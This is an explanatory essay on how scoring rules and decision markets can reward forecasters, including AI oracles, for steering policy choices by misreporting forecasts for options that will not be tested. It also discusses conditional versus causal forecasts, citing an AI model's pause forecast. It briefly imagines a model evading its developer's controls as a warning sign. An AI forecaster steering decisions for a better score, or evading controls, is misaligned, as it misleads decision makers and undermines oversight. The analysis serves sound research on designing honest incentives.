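# Honest conditional forecasts of AI policy options when the forecast influences the choice

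## Conditional forecasts, scoring rules and decision rules

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular course of action. Governments and companies want such forecasts, from human experts or AI models, when they choose between policies. One proposal for safer AI is the "oracle", a system that makes predictions about the world but does not pursue goals of its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the formulas long used to reward human forecasters could serve as an oracle's objective. These formulas come mostly from weather forecasting, where they work well. Policy choice undermines them because, when the forecasts determine which policy is chosen, only the forecast for that policy can be compared with an outcome.

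Suppose a government, the decision maker, is choosing between two AI safety policies. Policy A would require developers to obtain a licence before any large training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Policy B would set up a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents. The government asks a forecaster how likely it is under each policy that three years will pass without a serious AI incident. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. Both numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of what licensing or incident reporting would achieve.

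For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a serious incident. It also assumes that the chance of an incident given that the government chooses A equals the chance that choosing A would produce. The two can differ when the government's reasons for choosing A carry information about the risk of an incident.

### Paying for a single forecast

Leave the choice aside for a moment and imagine that A is already law, whatever the forecaster reports. The government wants the forecaster's real opinion, and it can pay according to how the forecast turns out. A scoring rule is a formula for doing this: it takes the reported probability and the observed outcome and returns a payment. Write f for the reported chance of no serious incident, and let y be 1 if the three years pass without one and 0 if they do not. The Brier score is then

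−(f − y)²

so that a forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and one who was certain and wrong gets −1. A report of 0.6 earns −0.16 if no incident occurs and −0.36 if one does. The name comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, written when meteorologists had already been arguing for half a century about how to grade forecasts. Some authors add up the squared errors over both outcomes, which doubles every figure given here and changes nothing else.

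The other common choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The score is ln f if no incident occurs and ln(1 − f) if one does. It is much harsher on false certainty, since a forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train large language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of the log score.

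A forecaster reports before knowing the outcome, so they judge each possible report by its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. For a forecaster whose real belief is 0.6, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.280 | −0.754 |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
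| 0.6 (honest) | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.7 | −0.250 | −0.696 |
| 0.8 | −0.280 | −0.778 |
| 1.0 | −0.400 | minus infinity |

Honesty wins in both columns, and a little algebra shows that 0.6 is not a lucky case. Let p be the forecaster's belief. The expected Brier score is −p(1 − f)² − (1 − p)f², which rearranges to

−(f − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term penalizes misreporting, since it is zero when f equals p and negative otherwise. The second term does not contain f, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. For the log score, the expected value is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is positive when f is below p, zero when f equals p and negative when f is above p, so the honest report again maximizes the expected score.

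A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximize the expected score. If other reports can do equally well, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of paying an expert five dollars regardless of the report or the outcome. A rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, also fails to be strictly proper, though fewer reports tie with the honest one. A forecaster who gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 expects the same score from any report above one half.

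Some plausible-looking rules can even reward a forecaster for feigning certainty. Suppose the government pays the forecaster f if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't, where f is the reported probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting it honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against this linear score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, though they concede that it has intuitive appeal.

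Strict properness concerns a forecaster who cares only about the expected score, and so is risk-neutral and has no stake in whether the government licenses training runs. Chen and Kash (2011) state this assumption explicitly in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, and note that people with an interest in the decision may misreport to get the decision they want. The assumption rules out that motive, so any remaining dishonesty must come from the payment scheme.

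### Why predictable outcomes pay more

The term that the forecaster cannot influence, −p(1 − p), is an honest forecaster's expected score, and it differs between policies. It is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 under policy A and −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 under policy B. The forecaster therefore expects a better score under B, despite considering it much the worse policy, because serious incidents are likely under B and a likely event is easier to predict than one that could go either way. The expected score is lowest, at −0.25, when p is one half, and rises to zero as the outcome becomes certain, whether good or bad. The log score gives the same order, with −0.673 under A and −0.500 under B.

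Weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, so a raw score reflects both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the weather is. To compare forecasters fairly, meteorologists use skill scores, which measure how far a forecaster improves on a reference forecast, usually the local historical average, as a share of the greatest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores of this form are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, so correcting for difficulty reintroduces an incentive to shade forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score the gain from shading becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a government making one large decision about AI cannot rely on that result.

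Could some cleverer formula be strictly proper and still pay every honest forecaster the same? No, and the reason is a theorem that describes all proper scoring rules at once. John McCarthy, the computer scientist, published a first version for finitely many outcomes in 1956; as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, later authors extended it, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the general form. In words: take the honest forecaster's expected score and plot it against the belief p. Call the curve G. The scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere like a hanging chain, and the score for any report comes from the straight line that touches the curve at that report. For a yes-or-no event, with G′ for the slope of G, the formula is

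S(f, y) = G(f) + G′(f)(y − f)

Replacing y with the belief p gives the expected score of someone who believes p and reports f. This score is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at f. Because the curve bends upwards, it lies above each tangent except at the point of contact, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score only by honestly reporting p. Setting G(p) = −p(1 − p) in the formula gives the Brier score.

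Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief. Such a function can take the same value at two beliefs, as the expected Brier score does at 0.2 and 0.8, but never at three, so the expected score must vary with the belief. The Brier score's reward for predictability is one form of this variation.

A designer can add to the Brier score a bonus of 1 whenever the three years pass without a serious incident. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't change the best report, and the rule remains strictly proper. But the honest forecaster's expected score becomes −p(1 − p) + p = p², which is 0.36 under A and 0.04 under B, so the forecaster now scores higher under A instead of B. This change matters a great deal when the report helps decide which policy the government adopts, but if the forecast changes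 nothing, the bonus is wasted money.

### From forecasts to a choice

To choose between the policies, the government needs a decision rule, a method fixed in advance for turning the two forecasts into a choice. Chen and colleagues define a decision rule as a function that takes a set of forecasts, one probability distribution for each option, and returns a probability of choosing each option. This allows for a lottery, such as adopting the better-looking policy with probability 0.9. The most natural rule is the max rule, which always takes the option with the best forecast, so reports of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B lead to A. If more than two outcomes matter, the decision maker can assign a value to each outcome and take the option with the highest expected value, which Chen and Kash treat as the same idea in a wider setting.

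Suppose the forecaster reports honestly and the government, following the max rule, starts licensing training runs. Three years later, the government can score the 0.6 against whether a serious incident has occurred. It cannot score the 0.2, because nobody can rerun those three years with voluntary reporting instead of licences. Adopting B afterwards would test a different claim, about B following three years of A. Another country's experience with B would be useful evidence, but it would not be the outcome that was forecast.

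If the forecaster had put B at 0.05 or 0.55, the max rule would still have selected A and the payment would have been the same. Even a government that made a hundred such choices could check its forecasts only for the policies it chose, because it would have no record of outcomes for the ones it rejected. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) distinguish two kinds of correctness in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A set of conditional forecasts is observationally correct if it is right about every option that has some chance of being chosen once the forecasts are made, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the options that have no chance. The decision maker needs at least some counterfactual accuracy, because A is a sensible choice only if B really is worse.

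McCarthy's early work shows why weather forecasting never raised the issue. In a letter about his 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, where the first task is to get the weatherman to disclose what he actually believes. The client chooses among actions whose payoffs depend on the weather, but an action such as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the forecast can be tested whatever the client does. The 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues quote the passage and observe that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

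The policy example deliberately violates this assumption. The forecast influences which policy the government chooses, and that choice determines whether the chance of avoiding a serious incident is 0.2 or 0.6. Knowing that a scoring rule is strictly proper in McCarthy's setting is therefore no longer enough. Chen and colleagues ask whether a scoring rule and a decision rule are strictly proper as a pair, because the decision rule determines which of the forecaster's statements will be tested against an outcome. They use the term "decision scoring rule" for a payment formula that can also depend on which option the decision maker took and how probable that choice was.

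### Decision markets

A government can draw on many forecasters through a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The price serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version for choices, the decision market, in a 1999 article. He first put the idea online in April 1996, according to Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026). A decision market has a separate betting market for each option, in which traders bet on the outcome that would follow if the decision maker took that option. The decision maker consults the prices and chooses an option, then settles the bets on that option, cancels all the others and returns their stakes.

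Refunding traders when a policy is not chosen allows the price of a contract to reflect a conditional probability. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if A is in force and three years pass without a serious incident, and refunds the purchase price if the government does not choose A. A trader who thinks there is a 0.6 probability of avoiding a serious incident for three years under A, and who can buy at 50 cents, expects to gain 10 cents if the government picks A and loses nothing if it picks B. The contract is attractive to this trader at any price below 60 cents, however likely the trader thinks the government is to choose A.

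Without such contracts, an observer can seldom work out conditional probabilities from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes an unusually favourable case from July 2026. In a single day, news about a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary raised the market's probability that he would withdraw from 9% to 96%, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing that 9-point gain by the 0.87 rise in the probability of withdrawal suggests that his withdrawal was worth about 10 points to the party. This estimate is valid only if the news affected the election solely through the withdrawal, and it was possible only because a scandal moved the prices so sharply. A decision market would have shown both conditional prices all along.

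These markets can also use scoring rules. In the design Chen and colleagues study, the market opens with a starting forecast, each participant in turn may revise it, and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Participants therefore expect to gain by improving the forecast and to lose by making it worse. The previous forecast is already fixed, so subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best, and in an ordinary prediction market someone who cares only about the current trade does best by being honest. For decisions, Hanson suggested running one such market for each option and voiding the markets for the options not taken. He did not analyze the incentives this would create, and no outcome will ever test the forecasts in the voided markets.

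## Why a forecaster paid for accuracy may misreport the options

Suppose the government asks for both forecasts, follows the max rule, and pays the forecaster the Brier score on whichever policy it adopts. The forecaster still believes that the chance of three years without a serious incident is 0.6 under licensing (policy A) and 0.2 under voluntary reporting (policy B). If the forecaster reports honestly, the government adopts A, and the forecaster expects a score of −0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the government adopts B, and the forecaster expects a higher score of −0.16.

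The forecaster is not penalized for the false forecast, because nobody will see what three years of licensing would have brought. The forecast for B is honest, and a serious incident will probably confirm it, so the forecaster's track record will look good afterwards. The forecaster gains 0.08, while the country's chance of avoiding a serious incident falls from 0.6 to 0.2. This is an example of steering, which means misreporting forecasts to change which option the decision maker chooses.

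This forecaster does not care which policy is chosen, so its only motive for misreporting is a better score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses experts who do care.

### When steering pays

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, the better option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the worse one with 0.25, but the forecaster gains by reporting 0.2 for the better option. Boeken and colleagues rework the example with the Brier score, under which an honest report scores −0.25 and the lie about −0.19. Hudson finds the same incentive with the log score in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025).

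Steering does not always pay. Write a and b for the forecaster's beliefs about the better and the worse policy. Under the Brier score, the gain from getting the worse policy adopted is

a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b)

The first factor is positive, so steering raises the forecaster's expected score exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 1. In the policy example the gain is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the beliefs were 0.9 and 0.7, the better policy would also be the more predictable one, and the forecaster would do best by being honest. But if a government is choosing between two policies that are both more likely to fail than to succeed, steering always raises the expected score. The log score gives the same condition, because an honest forecaster's expected log score also depends only on how far the belief is from one half.

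In Hudson's medical example, a type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra intensive care and a 20% chance with it. The chances of survival, 0.1 and 0.8, add up to less than 1, so the outcome is easier to predict without the care. The forecaster does best by honestly reporting 90% mortality without the care and falsely reporting even higher mortality with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 instead of the −0.16 it would expect if the hospital provided the care and the forecast were honest.

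In all these cases the forecast for the adopted option is honest, but under other decision rules it can be false too. Suppose the government will adopt voluntary reporting (B) only if its forecast is at least 0.3 and higher than the one for licensing (A). The forecaster can then get B adopted by reporting 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, both of which are false. Overstating B by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01 to −0.17, which is still better than the −0.24 for honesty. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if nothing restricts how the choice depends on the forecasts, scores such as Brier's cannot guarantee an honest forecast even for the adopted option.

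### No deterministic rule rewards honesty about everything

Othman and Sandholm show that no payment formula can make full honesty the only best report if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same choice. This holds even if the formula takes account of both forecasts and of which policy the government adopted.

The proof starts with any three possible forecasts for A and any three for B, which make nine pairs. The decision rule must select the same policy for at least five of them. Suppose that policy is A. Because there are only three forecasts for A, two of the five pairs, P and Q, must have the same forecast for A and differ only in the forecast for B. If one forecaster believes P and another believes Q, they agree about A, and the government adopts A whichever of the two pairs they report. They therefore expect the same score as each other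 from reporting P, and the same score as each other from reporting Q. Strict properness would require the first to expect a higher score from P than from Q, and the second to expect the reverse, which is impossible.

A deterministic decision maker can achieve at most a weaker property, quasi-strict properness. Chen and Kash call a payment formula quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if no misreport earns more than an honest report, and any report that misstates an option the decision maker might then take earns strictly less. The forecaster can still misstate the other options without losing any payment. Othman and Sandholm defined the property slightly differently, and their definition mishandles ties. Chen and Kash point out that the formula Othman and Sandholm recommend violates that definition when two options both have a probability of 0.5.

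### What the max rule demands of the payment

Quasi-strict properness limits the scores an honest forecaster can expect, including at the boundary between choices. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs change gradually, from a pair for which the government would adopt A to a pair for which it would adopt B. At the crossing point, the forecaster must expect the same score from either policy. If A gave a higher expected score there, a forecaster whose beliefs lay just on B's side could shade the forecasts very slightly, get A adopted and gain nearly all of the difference, since such a small misstatement barely lowers the expected score.

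Under the max rule, the crossing point is where the two policies have equal chances of success. Any formula that treats both policies alike therefore satisfies the boundary condition. The Brier score treats them alike, so it must have some other flaw.

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports a chance of success p for the adopted policy. For the Brier score, G is higher at 0.2 than at 0.6. Under the max rule, a forecaster who believed that one policy had a 0.6 chance of success and the other a 0.2 chance would therefore expect a higher score from reporting the better policy as below 0.2 and the other honestly. To remove this incentive, G must never fall as p rises. G cannot stay level either, because strictly rewarding honesty about the adopted policy requires G to be strictly convex, and a strictly convex curve with the same height at two points dips between them.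 An honest forecaster must therefore expect a higher score when the adopted policy is more likely to succeed.

That condition rules out every symmetric scoring rule. A rule for a yes-or-no event is symmetric if swapping the labels of the two outcomes leaves every score unchanged. For example, a forecaster who said 0.8 and saw a success gets the same score as one who said 0.2 and saw a failure. The Brier and log scores are both symmetric. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster expects the same score when the chance of success is 0.2 as when it is 0.8, so the expected score cannot keep rising with the chance of success.

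Hudson explains why a decision maker would want to keep the scoring rule symmetric. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy without anyone having to write down which outcomes are good and how good they are. Doing so is fairly easy for one yes-or-no question about serious incidents, but much harder when the forecasts describe many possible futures for an economy or a technology. A government may be able to say which of two such forecasts it prefers, yet be unable to put a number on every outcome in advance. Hudson notes that specifying human values in full is one of the famously hard parts of making AI systems pursue what people want.

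### Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule

If the government can say what counts as success, a simple repair exists. Othman and Sandholm propose paying a forecaster who reported f for the adopted policy

1 − (1 − f)² if it succeeds, and −f² if it fails

This is the Brier score plus the bonus of 1 for success, so an honest forecaster again expects p² from the adopted policy, which rises with p as the max rule requires. Reporting f instead of p lowers the expected score by (f − p)². If the forecaster believes A has a 0.6 chance of success and B has a 0.2 chance, four possible pairs of reports compare as follows.

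| Report for A | Report for B | Policy adopted | Expected Brier score | Expected asymmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | A | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | B | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | B | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | A | −0.33 | 0.27 |

Understating A's prospects to steer the choice, which was the most profitable report under the Brier score, now lowers the forecaster's payoff by 0.32. No other lie does better than honesty, because a report earns at most 0.04 if it gets B adopted and at most 0.36 if it gets A adopted.

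The bonus has to be large. In this example, anything above 0.2 would deter steering, but the government does not know the forecaster's beliefs when it sets the payment. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest forecaster expects −0.06 from a policy with a 0.2 chance of success and about −0.02 from one with a 0.05 chance, so it again prefers the policy that is almost certain to fail. The expected score rises with the chance of success, p, over the whole range only if the bonus is at least 1. No fixed bonus is enough for the log score, because the slope of its expected value falls without limit as p approaches zero. Among policies with a sufficiently low chance of success, the forecaster would always prefer the one with the lowest.

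Even with the right bonus, the government learns little about B, since any report for B below 0.6 still earns the forecaster 0.36. The government can trust that A is the better policy and has a 0.6 chance of success, but it cannot reliably tell from the forecasts how much licensing improves on voluntary reporting.

A government that cares about the size of the improvement needs a different decision rule, and the boundary condition then starts to matter. Suppose licensing (A) is expensive, so the government will adopt it only if its forecast is at least 0.1 higher than the one for voluntary reporting (B). If a forecaster believes 0.55 for A and 0.5 for B and reports honestly, the government adopts B and the forecaster expects a payment of 0.25 under the asymmetric rule. By reporting 0.6 for A instead, the forecaster gets A adopted and expects 0.30. The government can remove this incentive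 by paying differently for the two policies. If it adopts B, it can add 0.01 to the payment whatever happens and another 0.2 if the policy succeeds. The honest forecaster then expects (p + 0.1)² from B and p² from A, and prefers A exactly when the government does.

Chen and Kash prove that this method works generally. The decision maker assigns each option a strictly convex function of its forecast, chooses the option whose function has the highest value, and derives the payments from those functions by the tangent construction used for ordinary scoring rules. Chen and Kash remark that the method even covers a decision maker who wants the option whose chance of success is farthest from one half. But the decision maker must commit to the decision rule beforehand, and the forecaster must know it. The guarantee fails if a minister asks for forecasts under one rule and then decides by another.

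Chen and Kash also extend the asymmetric rule to more than two outcomes. The government gives each outcome a non-negative value u, and if U is the expected value implied by the forecast for the adopted policy, the forecaster receives 2Uu − U². With values of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is Othman and Sandholm's formula again. Chen and Kash also call the extended version quasi-strictly proper, but that seems too strong. The payment depends on the forecast only through U, so two different forecasts with the same expected value earn the same in every outcome, and the forecaster has no reason to get anything beyond the expected value right. Suppose a government values a mild incident halfway between no incident and a disaster. It could not tell from such a forecast whether to expect a mild incident or an even chance of no incident and a disaster.

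### Traders who profit from a bad choice

The repair fails with many forecasters. Chen and colleagues describe a company that uses a decision market and the max rule to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. It pays traders only for improving the forecast of the option it picks. When the last trader arrives, the market puts solar's chance of profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

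An honest trader would lower solar's price to 1/3. The company would then choose wind, where the trader has improved nothing, so the trader would earn zero despite having saved the company from a mistake. Suppose the trader also claims that wind cannot make a profit. The company now invests in solar, and the trader is paid for correcting solar's price. The example uses the version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors over both outcomes, so a trader who moves a price to its correct value expects to earn twice the square of the correction, which here is 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9. The company invests in solar, as it would have without the trader, but it now knows how poor that investment is and has a false estimate for wind.

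Here the company pays the trader for bad news about an option only if it goes ahead with that option. Good news can also give a trader a reason to misreport. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager hiring one of two developers. Market prices give the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. A trader who believes the chances are 70% and 80% can correct only the first developer's price. To be paid for that correction, the trader must get the first developer hired, despite being the weaker candidate, by pushing the second developer's price below 70%.

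A lone forecaster under the Brier score favours the most predictable option, but a trader in a decision market favours the option whose price is most wrong, because the reward grows with the correction. The success bonus in Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule doesn't change the trader's motive, because a trader is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. If the policy succeeds, both forecasts earn the bonus and it cancels, so the market pays exactly what it would under the Brier score.

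Chen and Kash identify why this subtraction, harmless in an ordinary prediction market, causes trouble in a decision market. The old forecasts for A and B have different expected scores. A trader who influences the choice also influences which score the market maker subtracts, and would prefer it to be the lower one.

### Exaggerating the inferior option

In both of those examples, the trader understates the better option. Othman and Sandholm found a subtler manipulation, in which a trader exaggerates the worse one. Suppose the government runs a decision market for its two policies, and prices stand at 0.6 for licensing and 0.2 for voluntary reporting. A trader believes that the price for licensing is right but that the price for voluntary reporting should be 0.5. If the trader honestly raises it to 0.5, the government still adopts licensing and the trader earns nothing. If the trader raises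 it to just over 0.6, the government adopts voluntary reporting. Under the Brier score, the trader then expects to gain about 0.08, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for moving the price from 0.2 to 0.5, less about 0.1² = 0.01 for overshooting.

Pushing the price of licensing (A) below 0.5 would earn the trader the full 0.09, but it is risky. If a later trader restores the price and the government adopts A, the first trader loses money for having moved a correct price to a wrong one. Exaggerating B avoids this risk. If the government chooses A, the trader neither gains nor loses, because they have not moved A's price, and if it chooses B, they expect a profit. Chen and Kash therefore call this manipulation "safe".

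The same thing happens under any scoring formula that rewards honesty about the adopted policy and does not jump when a forecast changes slightly. Suppose the market is right about A, and a trader believes that B is slightly worse than A but much better than its price implies. If the trader reports honestly, A is adopted and the trader earns nothing, because A's price was already right. If the trader instead pushes B's price just above A's, B is adopted and the trader is paid for a large and mostly truthful correction, losing very little for the slight overstatement. So under the max rule, no choice of scoring formula will stop traders from sometimes profiting by causing an inferior choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites this result as a reason why running real decisions through something like a prediction market is hard.

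Later traders who share the first trader's beliefs may not correct the price. Once B stands just above 0.6, a second trader could restore it to 0.5, but the government would then adopt A, and the second trader would earn nothing for the correction. A trader with different beliefs may have a reason to move the price. Chen and Kash give an example in which prices are stuck at 0.8 and 0.81 when a trader arrives who believes they should be 0.79 and 0.74. This trader thinks both prices are wrong and can therefore expect to profit in at least one of the two markets, whichever option the trader expects the decision maker to take.

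Othman and Sandholm suggest choosing the scoring formula that keeps the incentive to exaggerate as small as possible, since no formula removes it. Chen and Kash consider traders with faith in the market, who expect the final prices to be right whatever they themselves do. Such traders would see no chance of influencing the choice, so they would do best by reporting honestly. That belief is hardest to hold near the close of trading, when a manipulator may make the last trade.

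Chen and Kash also suggest paying a few traders without subtracting the previous score. Once a day, for example, the market maker could pick a trader at random and pay that person the full asymmetric score, as if no one else were in the market. If the trader expects to trade last, honesty is then optimal again, and a stuck price can move. The drawback is that full payments don't cancel each other, so the market maker's potential loss grows with every offer. In a normal market, the score subtracted from each trader's payment cancels the score paid to the previous trader, so the market maker pays only for the total improvement from the opening forecast to the final one, however many people trade.

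### Do people actually do it?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people with no stake in a decision would steer it to make trading profits. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls, knew whether each held 32 or 68 black balls, and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. A computer played a decision maker who wanted a black ball. It drew from the urn with the higher final price and voided the other market. In a comparison group, the computer drew from both urns, so there was no decision to steer.

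Traders working alone did manipulate. In rounds where manipulation would have been profitable, the combined pricing error across the two markets was about 5.7 points higher than the comparison group's roughly 33 points. Across all rounds, the worse urn finished with the higher price 21.8% of the time, against 17.4% in the comparison group. The researchers call these effects small, and they are surprisingly small given how much the experiment encouraged manipulation. The researchers excluded nearly half the candidates for failing a test of the rules and displayed the expected payout in each market. Manipulation also paid about five times as much as honesty on average. But the session lasted about 15 minutes and paid about $2.50, so traders had little time or reason to work out a strategy.

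In a second experiment, Teschner and colleagues put two traders in each market and found no sign of manipulation. They conclude that the problem largely disappears once a trader can no longer count on making the last move. Their estimate is too imprecise to settle this. The estimated effect on pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the true effect could be as large as the one in the first experiment.

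The design also favoured talking down the better urn over exaggerating the worse one. A trader who exaggerates the worse urn avoids the danger that Teschner and colleagues describe, in which a rival pushes the better urn's price back up. But whenever the two urns differed, they differed by 36 balls, so if the better urn was correctly priced, a trader would have had to overstate the worse one by more than a third of the scale to make it look better. Exaggeration is most tempting when two options are nearly equal and the market has badly underrated one of them, and the experiments included no pairs that were close but unequal.

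## Forecasts given a choice and forecasts of its effect

A forecaster who reports every probability sincerely and does not want to steer the choice can still mislead a government. The licensing example avoided this problem by assuming that the government's choice is not evidence about the risk. But governments often choose for reasons that concern the risk. If a government halts AI training only when something has alarmed it, a halt is evidence that something alarming has happened.

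Suppose a government is considering a pause on large training runs and wants to know the chance of a serious AI incident over the next three years. Before it decides, warning signs may appear, such as a model evading its developer's controls during testing. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a pause | Incident risk with a pause | Incident risk without a pause |
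|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| No warning signs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The pause lowers the risk in both rows. Suppose the government asks how likely an incident is given that it pauses. It pauses with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and warning signs account for 0.18 of that. Given a pause, there is therefore a 69% chance that warning signs have appeared, and the risk is 0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 29%. Given no pause, there is only a 3% chance that warning signs have appeared, and the risk is about 11%. Someone comparing the two forecasts could conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk.

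We can find the effect of the pause by fixing the policy and leaving the chance of warning signs at 0.2. If the government paused regardless of the signs, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%. If it never paused, the risk would be 18%. So the pause cuts the risk by a third, even though both conditional forecasts were correct.

Let Y stand for a serious incident and A for a pause. P(Y|A), the probability of an incident given the news that the government has paused, is 29% here. P(Y|do(A)), the probability if someone imposes the pause from outside without changing anything that came before it, is 12%. The selection effect is the difference between these two probabilities. Both are averages of the same two risks under a pause, 40% with warning signs and 5% without. The conditional forecast weights these risks by how likely warning signs are given a pause, while the causal forecast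 uses how likely they are in general.

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting 29%, because that is how often incidents follow a pause. If the forecaster instead reports 12%, which is the number the government needs, and the government then pauses, the forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.03 worse.

The forecasts are more misleading when the government responds more reliably to warning signs. If it always paused after warning signs and never otherwise, the conditional forecasts would be 40% with the pause and 10% without it, but the pause would have the same effect as before.

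### An AI model's forecast of a pause

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) ran into this problem when it asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model answered about 62% given that the United States legislated a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% given that it did not.

The model put the chance of such a law at 1.5%. Its explanation was that only a shock could push a Republican Congress and an executive that favoured faster AI development into so drastic a step within weeks, and that heavy damage was likely in any world with such a shock. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question. A policymaker who saw only the two percentages would have taken them as a strong argument against the pause.

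FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who is about to choose, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company restricts the method to cases where one specific person or body is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A foundation awarding a grant meets all four conditions. Congress is a poor fit because it has hundreds of members, no fixed date for a vote and the power to repeal what it passes. FutureSearch says the method did not fix the pause forecast.

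The company's evidence is that the model's written reasoning resembles a good human adviser's, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with measured effects. The new wording also does not fix the scoring problem. If anyone later pays or trains the forecaster according to what happened after people's actual choices, the forecaster again does best by reporting the conditional probability.

### Letting the forecasts decide

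The forum writer Anders_H gave an early general account of the problem in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). In the post's example, voters use a market to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. The world has seven equally likely states, and the winner doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any of them, so the risk is 2/7 under either president. But Clinton wins in three of the states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in the other four, one of which also has an attack. The market therefore shows a risk of 1/3 given Clinton and 1/4 given Bush, and voters who follow it elect Bush to reduce a risk that their choice doesn't affect.

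Statisticians usually handle this by identifying whatever influences both the choice and the outcome, forecasting the risk separately for each case, and averaging those forecasts, weighting each by the overall probability of its case, as in the calculation that gave 12% for the pause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* rejects running a separate market for each case as impractical. Ten yes-or-no influences would require 1,024 markets for each option, nearly all of which would end in refunds, and traders might not agree on what the influences are.

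The post's preferred solution is for the government to commit absolutely to choosing by the market's closing prices. Warning signs could then influence the decision only through the prices, where every trader can see their effect. If the market closed before any signs could appear, a pause would not be evidence about them, and the market would give the forecasts the government wants, 12% and 18%.

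### Dynomight's coins

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that even this commitment fails. Dynomight was criticizing futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose a society's goals and decision markets choose the policies to reach them.

Dynomight's argument starts from the refund, which means a trader should care only about the cases in which the decision maker takes the option. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. The average is 40%, so a contract that pays a dollar on heads is worth 40 cents. But if the seller will first scan the coin to find its true bias, and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails, the bet goes ahead only with the 60% coin. The contract is then worth 60 cents, although the buyer's opinion of the coin has not changed.

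In the next step, a market replaces the scanner, and the organizer will flip the coin only if the price closes above 50 cents. If other traders know anything about the coin, the price is more likely to close that high when the coin is good, so the market acts as a less reliable scanner. A trader should therefore pay more than 40 cents.

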